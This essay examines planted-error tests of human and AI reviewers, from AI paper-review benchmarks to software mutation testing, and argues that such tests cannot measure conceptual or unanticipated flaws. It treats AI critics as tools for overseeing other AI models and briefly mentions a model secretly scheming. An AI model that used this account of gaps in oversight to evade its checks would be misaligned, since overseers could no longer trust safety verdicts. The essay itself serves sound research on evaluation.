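# Errors That Cannot Be Planted: Conceptual Flaws and Unanticipated Failures in Tests of Reviewers and AI Critics

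## How planted-error tests work and which errors they may miss

A planted-error test measures how well a reviewer finds errors. A tester plants errors in a piece of work, such as a research paper or a computer program, and gives it to a reviewer who does not know where they are. The score is the share of planted errors that the reviewer reports. The reviewer may be a person or a critic, meaning an AI model that reports faults in a piece of work. Software engineers were already planting bugs in programs in the 1970s. Researchers now use the method to compare AI models that review scientific papers, and people who work on AI safety hope to use it on critics that check the work of other AI models.

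Planted-error tests are one kind of known-answer test, in which the tester already knows the correct verdict on each case. Known-answer tests can also use natural errors, which authors make unintentionally, but only once someone has found them, for example when a paper is corrected or retracted. Testers who plant errors don't have to wait for someone to find them.

The main objection to the method is that testers can plant only the errors they can think of and build. A critic with a high score might still pass a paper that answers the wrong question, or one that goes wrong in a way nobody has seen before.

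### An invented example

Suppose a school district wants to know whether its after-school reading club helps pupils understand their schoolbooks. Two analysts run a trial and write a short report. They use a lottery to choose which 60 of 120 applicants attend the club for twelve weeks. Before and after, each of the 120 pupils reads a passage aloud, and speech-recognition software counts the words read correctly per minute. The club's pupils go from 80 words a minute to 98, and the others from 81 to 89. The gains are 18 and 8, so the analysts credit the club with 10 extra words a minute. They mention an earlier trial in another city that found a similar gain, and they recommend keeping the club.

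A tester who believes the report is sound plants three errors in it. She changes the headline gain from 10 to 12. She changes the length of the club from twelve weeks to ten in the summary but not in the body. In the sentence about the earlier trial, she replaces "a similar gain" with "no gain", the reverse of what that trial found.

The reviewer reads the altered copy and writes five comments. Two identify the wrong subtraction and the mismatch in weeks. None deals with the earlier trial, which the reviewer would have had to look up. Recall, the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds, is two out of three for the planted errors.

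That leaves three comments. In the first, the reviewer correctly points out that a table column headed "words per page" should read "words per minute", a mistake the analysts made themselves. In the second, the reviewer objects that the club attracted keener readers. This is a false alarm, a report of an error where there is none, because both groups had applied and a lottery divided them. In the third, the reviewer says that 120 pupils are too few, and two experts might well disagree about that. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* that a comment on a passage the tester left alone may point to an error that was already there or to no error at all, and that it takes an expert to tell which.

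Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers and therefore reports a figure for recall but not for false alarms. A reviewer who objected to every sentence would have perfect recall, so false alarms need to be measured too. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, do this by giving each reviewer a clean copy of every paper as well as three altered ones. They then judge what the reviewer flags on the clean copy, using panels of AI models for some complaints and computer algebra or code for others.

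The original does not have to be perfect. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) ask models to choose between a published experiment's design and a copy with an added flaw. The answer key is correct as long as the altered copy is less sound than the original. Similarly, the wrong column heading in the reading report doesn't affect the score, because the tester counts only the three changes.

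But recall on planted errors can differ from recall on all the errors in a document. *To Err Is Human (2025)*, a study of mistakes in published AI papers, defines recall as the share of all actual mistakes in a paper that a checker detects, but measures it on errors injected for the purpose. Say the analysts had made four errors of their own, and the reviewer found only the column heading. Recall over all seven errors would be three in seven, but the tester cannot calculate this because nobody has a list of the analysts' four errors.

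### Why people who supervise AI plant errors

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". Writing a program that must pass a set of tests is a crisp task. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Working out what a research result implies can be much harder, and human judgement about it may be systematically wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, because they expect AI models to do more and more of it, and a mistaken verdict that a system is safe could do great damage before anyone noticed. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, adds that the available check on the conceptual parts of this research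 is often human thought, which is comparatively weak.

Testing whether a critic helps with such work requires cases with known answers. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike (2023) wrote that a good test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to judge unaided, and have a known answer, but that real tasks this hard lack known answers. Crediting a colleague, Leike recommended taking a real question with a real response and making the response worse. The tester then shows each evaluator either the original or the worsened version, at random, and asks for the flaw. Only some evaluators get help from an AI model, so the comparison also measures how much the AI helps.

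In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) compared planting errors with the two usual ways of getting an answer. One is to run the work and see what happens, which is not an acceptable way to learn whether an AI agent's long series of actions would harm someone. The other is to pay better experts, but at some level of difficulty there are none. Planting errors requires neither, and the tester only needs to know that the altered response is most likely worse than the original, not how good the original was. Leike warned, though, that the choice of planted flaws matters a lot and that it is hard to make them natural.

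Test designers can also get known answers without planting errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that a specialist can judge and a layperson cannot, and research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends. They also propose planting errors in an exercise where one team has an AI agent hide mistakes in a body of papers and another team tries to catch them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) supplies annotated errors for experiments in which weaker models judge the work of stronger ones.

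### The objection in steps

1. Before anyone can plant an error, someone has to conceive of it. This is a point of logic, since planting means putting an error in on purpose. It bends a little when the tester lets an AI model or a random process alter the work, because the result may be a flaw that the tester never had in mind. The tester must then recognise the flaw, or take it on trust that the altered version is worse.
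2. The tester must then build the error, writing it into the work so that the result is really wrong and does not give itself away. That an unbuilt error cannot appear in the test is logic again. How many conceivable errors resist building is an empirical matter.
3. The score is direct evidence only about the types of error that the tester built. This too is logic: the score is a count of those errors and no others.
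4. Real work also contains errors of other types. This is an empirical claim, and only a look at real work can support it.
5. So the score sets no limit on the reviewer's total miss rate, the share of all the errors in real work that the reviewer overlooks. The conclusion follows by logic, so long as nobody knows how the reviewer does on the other types or how common they are.

A little algebra shows how loose the connection is. Let q be the share of natural errors that belong to types the tester built, a the reviewer's recall on those, and b the recall on the rest. Recall over everything is then

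R = q·a + (1 − q)·b.

The test measures a, provided that natural errors of a given type are as easy to find as planted ones, but it doesn't measure q or b. If a is 0.9 and q is 0.6, then R is 0.54 + 0.4b, so the reviewer may miss between 6% and 46% of all errors, depending on b. If q is only 0.2, the range is 2% to 82%.

Litvak notes that planted errors may be unlike the ones in real papers, which makes a uncertain, and that nobody knows how often each type occurs in real papers, which leaves q unknown. Litvak considers correcting for missed errors by assuming that, if reviewers catch a tenth of the planted errors of some type, real papers contain ten times as many errors of that type as reviewers report. This fails for any type that no reviewer catches, because the reviewers report zero errors of that type and any multiple of zero is zero.

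A single example would establish that other types of error exist, but evidence is needed to show how many there are and how serious they are. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure beforehand, because developers build AI agents to work in many settings without step-by-step instructions. This argument is weaker for a two-page report, which can go wrong in fewer ways than software that acts in the world. Bowkis and colleagues come closer to the reviewer's situation. They expect AI models to make "alien mistakes", errors unlike those people make. In their example, an agent testing whether another model is scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own) names the file scheming_test.py, so the model under test can learn what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. The example makes new types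 of error plausible but doesn't show how many there are. Zubeldia and colleagues, who build planted-error tests, acknowledge that their catalogue may not fully match the errors that occur naturally in papers.

A high score still has value, but anyone who reads it as an estimate of performance on real errors is assuming that the planted errors represent the real ones. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a Simon Fraser University course note on software testing, states this assumption explicitly, and programmers rely on it when they use planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remain. It is an empirical assumption that could hold for arithmetic slips and fail for design errors, even with the same reviewer and the same papers.

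### The errors under suspicion

All three errors in the altered reading report are local, meaning that an editor can repair each one where it occurs. A reviewer has to look outside the report to discover that it misreports an earlier trial, but changing two words corrects that error too. Tests of AI reviewers tend to use errors like these. Zubeldia and colleagues restrict theirs to objective errors that a reader can locate, and leave aside whether a paper is new or important.

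A conceptual flaw is a fault in the ideas or design of the work that no single small edit would repair. One variety is flawed framing, where the work addresses the wrong question. The reading report already had this flaw before the tester changed anything. The district asked whether pupils understand their schoolbooks, but the analysts measured how fast pupils read aloud. Even if every number is right, the report doesn't answer the district's question. Fixing this would take a different test and probably a new trial.

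An omitted consideration is something the work should have taken into account but did not mention. Suppose the reading club met in the hour when the same pupils used to get help with mathematics, and the analysts wrote nothing about how those pupils then did in mathematics. A reviewer has no faulty sentence to point to and must know, or at least suspect, the missing fact without help from the text.

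Planted-error tests may also miss unanticipated errors, which are of a type the tester has not thought of. Suppose the speech-recognition software had learned the passage and filled in words that pupils skipped, and did so more readily for pupils whom the club had taught to keep a steady pace. A tester who knew only trials in which teachers count words with a stopwatch would not think to plant that error. Anyone who has read this example now could, so whether a type of error is unanticipated depends on the tester and the time.

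These kinds of error can overlap, because "flawed framing" and "omitted consideration" describe what is wrong with the work, while "unanticipated kind" describes what the tester knows. A tester who has thought of a framing flaw can try to plant it, for instance by changing a trial's measure from understanding to reading speed. Ebadian and colleagues have a category for such flaws, in which the measure does not match the claim. So the main reasons to suspect that tests miss framing flaws and omissions are that these errors may be hard to build or that catalogues may hold too few of them. Only the unanticipated kind is ruled out from the start, because a tester has to think of an error before planting it.

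### Surprising the reviewer and surprising the tester

"Unanticipated" can also mean that the reviewer does not expect the error, and a planted-error test handles that case well. The tester keeps the catalogue secret and chooses errors that reviewers seldom look for. A reviewer who checks arithmetic from habit but never looks up a reference will miss the misreported trial and get a lower score.

Testers cannot plant errors they have not anticipated, so a test can underrate a reviewer who knows about errors that they don't. For example, a critic familiar with speech-recognition software might notice and report words that the software filled in. Since the comment matches none of the planted errors, it does not increase the critic's recall, and an adjudicator who has never heard of the problem may even count it as a false alarm.

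A new instance of an error is different from a new type of error. A wrong subtraction in a report published this morning is a new instance of an old type. Testers can produce an unlimited number of these, and a critic that had only memorised last year's examples would miss them. But results on wrong subtractions, however many are tested, do not show how a critic would handle a different type of error, such as a measure that does not fit the question.

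The tester decides how broadly to define each type of error. A catalogue with an entry called "errors of measurement" already covers the word-filling software, and one with an entry called "errors of reasoning" covers most things that can go wrong in a report. But the broader the entry, the more its errors differ in how hard they are to find, and the less a good score on some of them indicates about the others. If ten planted errors of measurement are all wrong units, a reviewer could catch nine of them and still not object to a trial that measures understanding by time taken.

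## What an error must be like to be planted

A tester can widen an entry in the catalogue by rewording it, but each planted error has to be a particular change to a particular text. Five conditions decide whether the change will serve:

1. A person or a program has to think of the error.
2. The tester has to be able to write it as an edit to an existing piece of work.
3. The rest of the work has to stay coherent, or the reviewer can find the error by looking for the join.
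4. People who know the subject have to agree that it is an error.
5. A grader has to be able to tell from a review whether the reviewer found it.

The wrong subtraction in the reading-club report meets all five conditions. The tester thinks of it at once and only has to change one number. Nobody disputes that 18 minus 8 is 10, and a comment that corrects the figure is easy to recognise. Unanticipated kinds of error fail the first condition. Conceptual flaws that testers do know about have difficulty meeting the other four.

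A tester plants errors by editing a document, so its contents limit which errors can be planted. The tester can create an omission by deleting a sentence, but only if the document originally covered the matter. The tester also can't plant a fault that lies outside the document. Suppose a study's speech-recognition software discarded the recordings of pupils who read very quietly, and the report describes the software in one sentence. The tester could add a sentence saying that these recordings were discarded, but then the reviewer would only have to react to that sentence, not suspect the problem unaided.

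A flawed framing is hard to plant without making the report inconsistent. In a better version of the report, the analysts would have tested understanding by asking pupils questions about a passage. To plant the actual report's flaw in that version, a tester would have to replace the questions with a count of words per minute, then change the scores, the units, the table headings and the sentence about the earlier trial to match. The result is a consistent report on reading speed only if she misses nothing. If she overlooks a heading, a reviewer can object to it and get credit without noticing that reading speed is the wrong measure.

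Whether an internally consistent report on reading speed contains an error depends on what the district wanted to know, and experts may disagree about how well speed indicates understanding. They may disagree even more about whether a question was worth asking. Such errors are also hard to grade. For a wrong subtraction, the answer key can list the error's location and the correction. But a reviewer who writes "I doubt this club does much for comprehension" may have spotted the framing flaw or may just be sceptical about reading clubs.

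### Five stages from a paper to a planted error

The benchmark that Nguyen and colleagues published in June 2026 illustrates these conditions. It draws on 74 papers in eight subjects, including econometrics, genomics and pure mathematics, and has four categories of error. Surface errors are small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign or a wrong subscript. Claim errors are false statements, such as a theorem missing one of its conditions. Reasoning errors break a proof, for example by skipping a case. Experimental errors include reversed cause and effect, misread results and p-hacking, which means running an analysis many times and reporting the best result.

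In the first stage, extraction, a program scans the paper's source file for places where an error could go and labels each with the kinds of error allowed there. Equations can receive only surface errors, proofs only reasoning errors, and paragraphs about experiments only experimental errors.

In the second stage, generation, an AI model reads the abstract and lists mistakes that would be plausible in the paper's field. It then picks some of the passages, writes a replacement for each, and explains how a careful reader could verify each error from the paper alone.

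The third stage, validation, is mechanical. A program throws out edits that change nothing, overlap with another edit or garble the source file.

In the fourth stage, verification, a different AI model answers four yes-or-no questions about each edit. The edit survives only if the model finds that the new passage is well formed, that the paper or the passage itself gives a concrete basis for judging it, that the edit contradicts that basis, and that the change is not merely cosmetic. In the fifth stage, injection, a program writes the surviving edits into the paper.

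The model generated 3,670 edits, of which 3,577 passed validation and 3,365 ended up in the papers, so the later stages removed only about 8%. Extraction rules out far more before any error is written, because the only places it makes available are equations, definitions or theorems, proofs, and paragraphs, which leaves out a paper's choice of question.

The verification stage also rules out similar errors. The concrete basis has to be something like a stated value, a definition or a later use of the same quantity, unless the passage describes a plainly bad method. A report that consistently measures the wrong thing may provide no such basis. The demand for coherence therefore conflicts with the demand for agreement. An edit that contradicts another passage is easy to prove wrong, but the contradiction also helps the reviewer find it, and avoiding contradictions makes the edit harder both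 to find and to prove wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the surviving edits by hand. They judged 33 to be valid errors, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. Some of the doubtful ones were bad splices, such as a number with two exponents in a row. Others were unsupported claims that could not be proved wrong because no identifiable passage contradicted them.

The best system caught 71.6% of the planted errors in a subset of 24 papers. It combined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview, an open-source program that has a model read a paper passage by passage and keep a running summary. When the researchers ran OpenAIReview with six different models and counted an error as caught if any of them reported it, recall rose to 83.3%. A commercial system called Reviewer3 caught only 26.5%, but it reports only the few comments it ranks as most important, so recall here partly measures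 how much a reviewer writes.

The best system caught 85.2% of the experimental errors, 83.3% of the false claims and 70.0% of the reasoning errors, but only 47.3% of the surface errors, such as wrong signs or subscripts. This is probably because many of the planted experimental errors are visible in a single sentence. In one example, the altered text calls a p-value of 0.20 strong evidence of an effect. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) A reviewer who knows this can object without reading anything else, but may have to follow the derivation to notice a wrong subscript. The 85.2% is good evidence that the system notices badly misdescribed experiments, but weaker evidence that it would notice an unsuitable design in a paper whose every sentence is reasonable.

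The grading also favours errors that can be located in a specific passage. A comment counts only if it roughly quotes the altered passage and a judge model matches its explanation to the planted error. Yet human reviewers often comment on a paper as a whole. When Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI comments on 70 conference papers, humans wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about paper-level matters such as novelty. A complaint about novelty doesn't prove that a paper is flawed, but such comments are a sign that the benchmark leaves out much of what human reviewers care about.

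Because an AI model writes the errors, they may also be the kind that AI models notice, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. In *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had eight models plant errors from the same eight categories in the same papers. On average, AI reviewers found 62% of the errors that GPT-5 wrote but 43% of those that xAI's Grok-4 wrote. The reviewers were also often more precise on errors that their own model had written. A score can therefore depend a good deal on which model planted the errors, even when the categories stay the same.

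### What the filters remove

A tester can try to plant errors without a catalogue of error types. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, argue that any fixed list covers only some of the possible mistakes, and that the listed ones may have little to do with a given paper's argument. They had an AI model extract each paper's main claims and write an error that would undermine each one. They told the model that the error should be a core conceptual flaw that fits the surrounding text and that a reader could detect from the text alone. The model could alter several passages to plant one error.

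They started from 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and had two models write errors for all of them. The same models then did most of the filtering.

| Errors remaining after each step | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the errors | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| It discards invalid ones | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| It discards ones that look too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
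| A program discards those whose original passage it can't find | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| The model searches the altered papers, and the researchers discard what it finds | 1,560 | 632 |
| The researchers discard papers that no longer compile | 1,287 | 468 |

Keeping one error per paper left 713 paper-error pairs. The models rejected almost no errors as invalid, and researchers largely agreed. Xi and colleagues had them check 118 of the planted errors, and they judged 110 valid. The models discarded errors mainly because they were easy, and GPT 5 rejected about four fifths of its own for that reason.

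This makes the scores hard to interpret. GPT 5 did best of five models, locating 39.1% of the errors when it could submit ten passages per paper. That is far below the 71.6% on the other benchmark, but recall is low partly because Xi and colleagues had discarded the errors that the model that wrote them could find again. The grading is generous in one respect, since a model can get credit for quoting the right passage even if it has misunderstood what is wrong there.

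In each of the eight invalid errors, the model had restated an assumption, reframed a simplification in the paper's problem setup, or drawn attention to a limitation the paper already had. These edits are closer to flawed framing than most, and the human judges did not accept them as new errors. Eight cases are too few to prove much, but they fit the idea that framing flaws fail as planted errors because people don't agree that they are errors.

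Testers who start from a paper's claims depend less on thinking of an error in advance, because they don't need a name for its type. But each error must still undermine something the paper asserts, so this method can't produce a paper that makes only true claims but leaves out a serious consideration.

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, tried to plant broader flaws. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, they ran a pilot in which each of 22,977 submissions received one AI-written review alongside the human ones. To test the reviewing system, they built a benchmark called SPECS from 120 papers from the previous year's conference. Its 783 planted errors concern a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness or significance. In their system, a paper's story includes the formulation of the problem and whether the evidence supports the main point.

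SPECS has light automatic filters. An edit was accepted if the passage it was meant to replace existed and the altered paper compiled. Two people independently inspected a random sample of 35 edits to check whether they were real errors. Both judged 22 to be valid errors that a review should mention and nine to be too minor to mention, and they disagreed on the other four. The 22 they both judged valid were six of the seven correctness errors, five of the six story errors, five of the eight evaluation errors, and three of the seven in each of presentation and significance.

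The numbers are small, but they suggest that errors of significance are hard to plant because people disagree about them or don't think they matter. The story errors are evidence on the other side, because a model wrote them as edits to existing papers and the two inspectors accepted nearly all of the ones they saw.

The full reviewing system caught 63.9% of the errors in SPECS, against 42.9% for a single prompt. Its lowest rate was 44.8%, for errors of significance. Authors and committee members at the conference who commented on the AI reviews most often complained of weak judgement of novelty, significance and impact. So the planted significance errors, though among the hardest to build well, showed the same weakness that users noticed. This is only a weak reason to plant them anyway, because if many of the significance edits were trivial, a sensible reviewer would have ignored them, and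 that would lower the score too.

### Planted flaws in reasoning and design

Researchers have successfully planted conceptual flaws. In *SciReview* (2026), experts take research texts that they or other experts have written, insert a few conceptual errors by hand, and explain what is wrong. The errors are plausible in context but have serious consequences. GPT-5.4 found the most, with an average recall of 62%. When any false alarm disqualified a run, its score fell to 10%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. The same kind of test can therefore cover conceptual errors as well as wrong signs, and it can distinguish a careful reviewer from one that raises many objections.

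*SciReview* does not allow planted errors that a reviewer could look up, falsehoods without support, or edits that make the text incoherent. A second abstract of *SciReview* adds that the experts may not rewrite a definition in a way that leaves the text coherent. The aim is to keep only errors that a reviewer can detect by working through the local argument again. Defining reading ability as words per minute, and keeping to that definition throughout a report, would probably not qualify as such an error, and many framing flaws are similar.

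Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted faults in the steps that lead from a paper's results to its conclusions, and from there to its headline finding. Some edits turned a correlation into a causal claim or removed the conditions under which a finding held. Others extended the conclusions beyond what the experiments supported. For example, one paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy, and the altered copy also mentioned a 7% gain that no experiment had produced. A third group of edits weakened a result until the conclusion no longer followed from it.

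The two researchers required each edit to damage the paper's soundness, change as little else as possible and be plausible, and they wanted the edits as a group to be varied. Three annotators with research experience in the field checked a sample and judged that 90% of the edits damaged soundness, but they often disagreed about which ones. Their agreement on that question was 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.62 on whether the edits were plausible. Some of the disagreement came from edits such as inserting the word "significant", which may or may not be a claim about statistics.

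Dycke and Gurevych then compared AI reviews of 391 damaged copies with reviews of the originals, measuring the number of comments on soundness, the share of positive remarks and the overall score. As a control they used 540 copies with harmless changes, such as British spelling in place of American. None of the dozen AI reviewers reacted significantly more to faulty reasoning than to harmless changes. A simulated reviewer that mentioned every planted fault did show a significant difference, so the method can detect a reviewer that notices the faults.

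They conclude from this that a reviewer that ignores faulty reasoning under these conditions will also fail on real papers, but that a reviewer that passes may still do badly, because the planted faults probably occur in different proportions from real ones. The second claim seems right, but the first needs some qualification, since reviews can mention a fault without changing much on average.

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, used a more direct measure on 115 of the same papers. They checked whether each review listed the planted fault among the paper's weaknesses. Their own system, ProReviewer, has an AI model keep a log of claims to check and questions to resolve as it reads. ProReviewer reported 27% of the faults, and the best of the other systems reported 21%. The systems were mostly different from the earlier ones, so the two results don't conflict, but they show that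 the grading method matters. ProReviewer sometimes recorded the fault in its log but left it out of the review. A grader who reads only the review would count that as a miss, and so would an author who receives it.

Faulty reasoning of this kind is between a local error and a conceptual flaw. A reviewer has to compare distant parts of the paper to find it, but the average damaged copy differed from the original in only two or three places, and reversing those edits would repair the paper.

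Medical journals planted flaws in study designs much earlier. In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented report of a drug trial, full of deliberate errors. The report's results did not support its conclusions, and 68% of the reviewers failed to notice. The rest noticed, which shows that a tester can plant an unsupported conclusion and a reviewer can catch it.

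Ten years later, Sara Schroter and colleagues reported an experiment with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the researchers altered three published trials and asked 607 reviewers to assess them. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the researchers added nine major and five minor errors, and that 418 to 522 reviewers took part for each paper. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. They most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in trial design. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* notes that in several such experiments no reviewer found every error, and some found none.

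A design flaw can be easy to plant even if it would be hard to fix in a real study, as biased randomisation shows. In the reading-club report, the tester could replace the lottery with a rule that gave the places to the first 60 applicants. This would take a few words, and the numbers could stay the same. But if the analysts had really run the trial that way, they would have to run a new one rather than reword the report, because the pupils who applied first may have been the keenest.

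The trick works because the report describes how pupils got their places. That description also makes the flaw easier to see than it might be in a real report, where analysts who filled the club on a first-come basis might write only that they "assigned" pupils to two groups. A reviewer who catches the planted flaw has shown that she recognises a bad method when a report describes it, but she may not think to ask about the method when the description is vague.

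### Types and instances

A tester who has thought of biased allocation can plant it in any trial report that describes how people got into each group. She can replace a lottery with allocation by order of application, alternate names on a list or teachers' choice. If a reviewer catches biased allocation in fifty varied reports, that is good evidence that the reviewer would catch a natural case in the fifty-first, provided it is about as visible as the planted ones. So the objection is weak for new instances of a known type of error, but it holds for types missing from the catalogue.

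Types of error that testers know about but find hard to build are a more practical problem. A tester who wants a coherent paper with a flawed framing can write the whole manuscript, as Baxt and colleagues did, instead of altering an existing one. She can also state the client's question in the text, so that the wrong measure contradicts it. Both methods take time, and experts may still disagree about the result. Automatic pipelines tend to plant errors that can be proved from a particular passage, so scores on their tests are weak evidence of the ability to catch flaws that leave a paper internally consistent, including some that researchers have known about for decades.

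## Whether catching planted errors predicts catching real ones: evidence from software

A reviewer's score on planted local errors could still indicate how well they catch conceptual flaws, if reviewers who catch more planted errors also tend to catch more of these flaws. Software engineers have studied this question for decades. They keep records of real bugs and the changes that fixed them, so researchers can compare planted bugs with real ones.

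### Estimating how many errors remain

Engineers first planted bugs to estimate how many real ones a program still contained. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to Harlan Mills. The technique adapts a method for counting fish, in which biologists release marked fish into a lake and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose a tester plants S errors, and a reviewer finds s of them along with n natural errors. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer has found about the same share of each. The estimated number of natural errors, N, then follows from n/N = s/S:

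N = nS/s.

If the tester plants 20 errors and the reviewer finds 16 of them, along with 8 natural errors, the estimated total of natural errors is 8 × 20/16 = 10. That means 2 natural errors should remain undetected.

Now suppose the work contains 16 natural errors, 10 local and 6 conceptual. The reviewer finds 80% of the local errors and none of the conceptual ones. All 20 planted errors are local, so she again finds 16 of them, along with 8 natural errors. The estimate is still that 2 errors remain, but the true number is 8. The three counts would be the same if the conceptual flaws did not exist, so no calculation from those counts can reveal the flaws.

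More generally, let the work contain Nᵢ natural errors of type i, let rᵢ be the reviewer's recall on that type, and let r be her recall on planted errors. On average she finds ΣNᵢrᵢ natural errors, so the estimate comes to about

(ΣNᵢrᵢ)/r.

In the example, the estimate is (10 × 0.8 + 6 × 0)/0.8 = 10. A type with zero recall adds nothing to the estimate, however many errors it includes, and a type that the reviewer finds a quarter as often as planted errors adds only a quarter of its true number. The estimate can also be too high. If the planted errors had been harder to find than the natural ones and the reviewer had found only 8 of the 20, the estimate would have been 20 natural errors, when there were actually 16.

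*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* already makes this criticism. It warns that if some bugs are inherently harder to find, the method will in effect count only the easier ones. Its remedy is to plant bugs with the same mix of difficulty as the real ones. In its example, an imaginary program has 2,000 bugs, of which 1,200 are easy to find, 600 are medium and 200 are hard. The 2,000 include 100 planted bugs, of which 60 are easy, 30 medium and 10 hard. A programmer finds 580 bugs, 29 of them planted and none of them hard. The estimated total is 580 × 100/29 = 2,000. This is correct even though she found no hard bugs, because missing the ten planted hard ones lowers her recall on planted bugs by the right amount.

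The same remedy works in the smaller example. If the tester plants 12 conceptual flaws as well as the 20 local errors, the reviewer finds 16 of the 32 planted errors, and the estimate becomes 8 × 32/16 = 16. The estimate can therefore include errors that the reviewer never finds, as long as the tester plants similar errors in the right proportion. She can't do this for a kind of error she hasn't anticipated, because she knows neither the right proportion nor how to build such errors.

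Matching planted errors to natural ones by type may not be enough either. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises an experiment with 17 Pascal programs written independently to do the same job. The researchers made 408 copies with one planted error each and measured how long each copy ran before it failed. Planted and natural errors were about equally hard to find overall, though both ranged widely in difficulty. Errors of the same type also differed in difficulty, so a tester who matches only the types may still plant errors that are too easy or too hard. Occasionally, a planted error corrected a natural one.

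How hard planted errors are to detect also depends on how testers choose them. Andrews and colleagues (2005) found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while automatically generated faults were similar to real ones. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Mutations*, point out that the builders of the hand-planted set had discarded 168 faults as too easy or too hard and kept only 130. In *FLAWS*, models similarly discarded errors that looked easy.

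### The coupling hypothesis

The best defence of planted errors comes from mutation testing, where programmers use planted faults to judge a program's tests. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. The collection of tests, called a test suite, plays the reviewer's role. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small artificial fault. It creates these faults by applying rules called mutation operators, such as "replace a plus with a minus" or "delete a statement". The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

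DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, proposed that tests which uncover simple errors are often effective at uncovering much more complex ones. They called this the coupling effect and treated it as an empirical principle that nobody could hope to prove. They reasoned that deep faults produce simple symptoms. If a programmer misunderstands what a customer wants, the misunderstanding shows up in the program as a missing path, a wrong choice of path, or an action that is wrong or absent.

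For example, suppose the reading-club analysts wrote a program to calculate the average gain that should skip pupils who missed the second reading. A mutation tool might delete the line that skips them. A test has to include an absent pupil to catch this mutant. The real programmer might instead have treated blank scores as zeros, not knowing that a blank means "absent". The same test would catch that mistake because the average would come out too low, even if whoever wrote the test never thought of blanks being misunderstood.

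If coupling is strong enough, the objection to planted errors is much weaker, because a tester could plant simple errors and still learn how a test suite would do on faults she never thought of.

Most mutants don't look like real faults, and they don't need to for this to work. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce examined changes to more than 5,000 programs in four languages. They found that a typical real fault involves three or four tokens (the smallest units of code, such as a name or a plus sign) and seldom matches any standard mutation operator. Coupling depends on which tests fail, so researchers have to run the tests to measure it.

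### 357 real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, did this on a large scale. They searched the records of five open-source Java programs, 321,000 lines in all, for changes that developers had labelled as bug fixes. They kept 357 of the 1,179 candidates, all faults that they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes. They then generated 230,000 mutants of the corrected programs by replacing constants, replacing operators such as plus signs, changing conditions and deleting statements.

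When developers fix a bug, they usually add or strengthen a test so that it fails on the old code and passes on the new. Just and colleagues therefore compared two test suites for each fault that differed only in that test. Only the suite with that test caught the real fault. If the test also caught a mutant that the other tests had missed, they counted the fault as coupled. By this measure, 262 of the 357 faults (73%) were coupled.

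Part of the link arises because a new test may run code that no earlier test ran, and it will then probably catch some mutants there. Some faults had several revealing tests, so there were 480 pairs of suites. The extra test caught new mutants in 94% of the pairs where it reached new code, but in only 59% of the pairs where it did not. On average, it caught 28 more mutants when it reached new code and two more when it did not. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a paper's appendix as well as its main text will probably find more errors of every kind.

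This measure shows whether a test that catches a real fault also catches mutants, but another test might catch the same mutants and miss the fault. Just and colleagues therefore also generated 35,141 test suites automatically. For 194 of the faults, some of these suites caught the fault and others missed it. For 182 of those 194, the suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites ran. For uncoupled faults, however, the correlation between mutation score and catching the fault was negligible or negative.

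The researchers then inspected all 95 uncoupled faults to see whether a mutation tool could have produced something equivalent.

| What the tool would need | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger version of an existing operator | 25 | The programmer gave a function its inputs in the wrong order |
| A new operator | 7 | The programmer forgot to convert some text before displaying it |
| No suitable operator exists | 63 | The algorithm was wrong (37 of the 63) |

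A better catalogue could therefore close about a third of the gap (32 of 95 faults). The other 63 make up more than a sixth of all the faults in the study. The 37 wrong algorithms are the closest to conceptual flaws, because developers had to rework the method itself to fix them. The remaining 26 include some very local mistakes, such as a wrong entry in a table of symbols, that a tool could reproduce only by chance.

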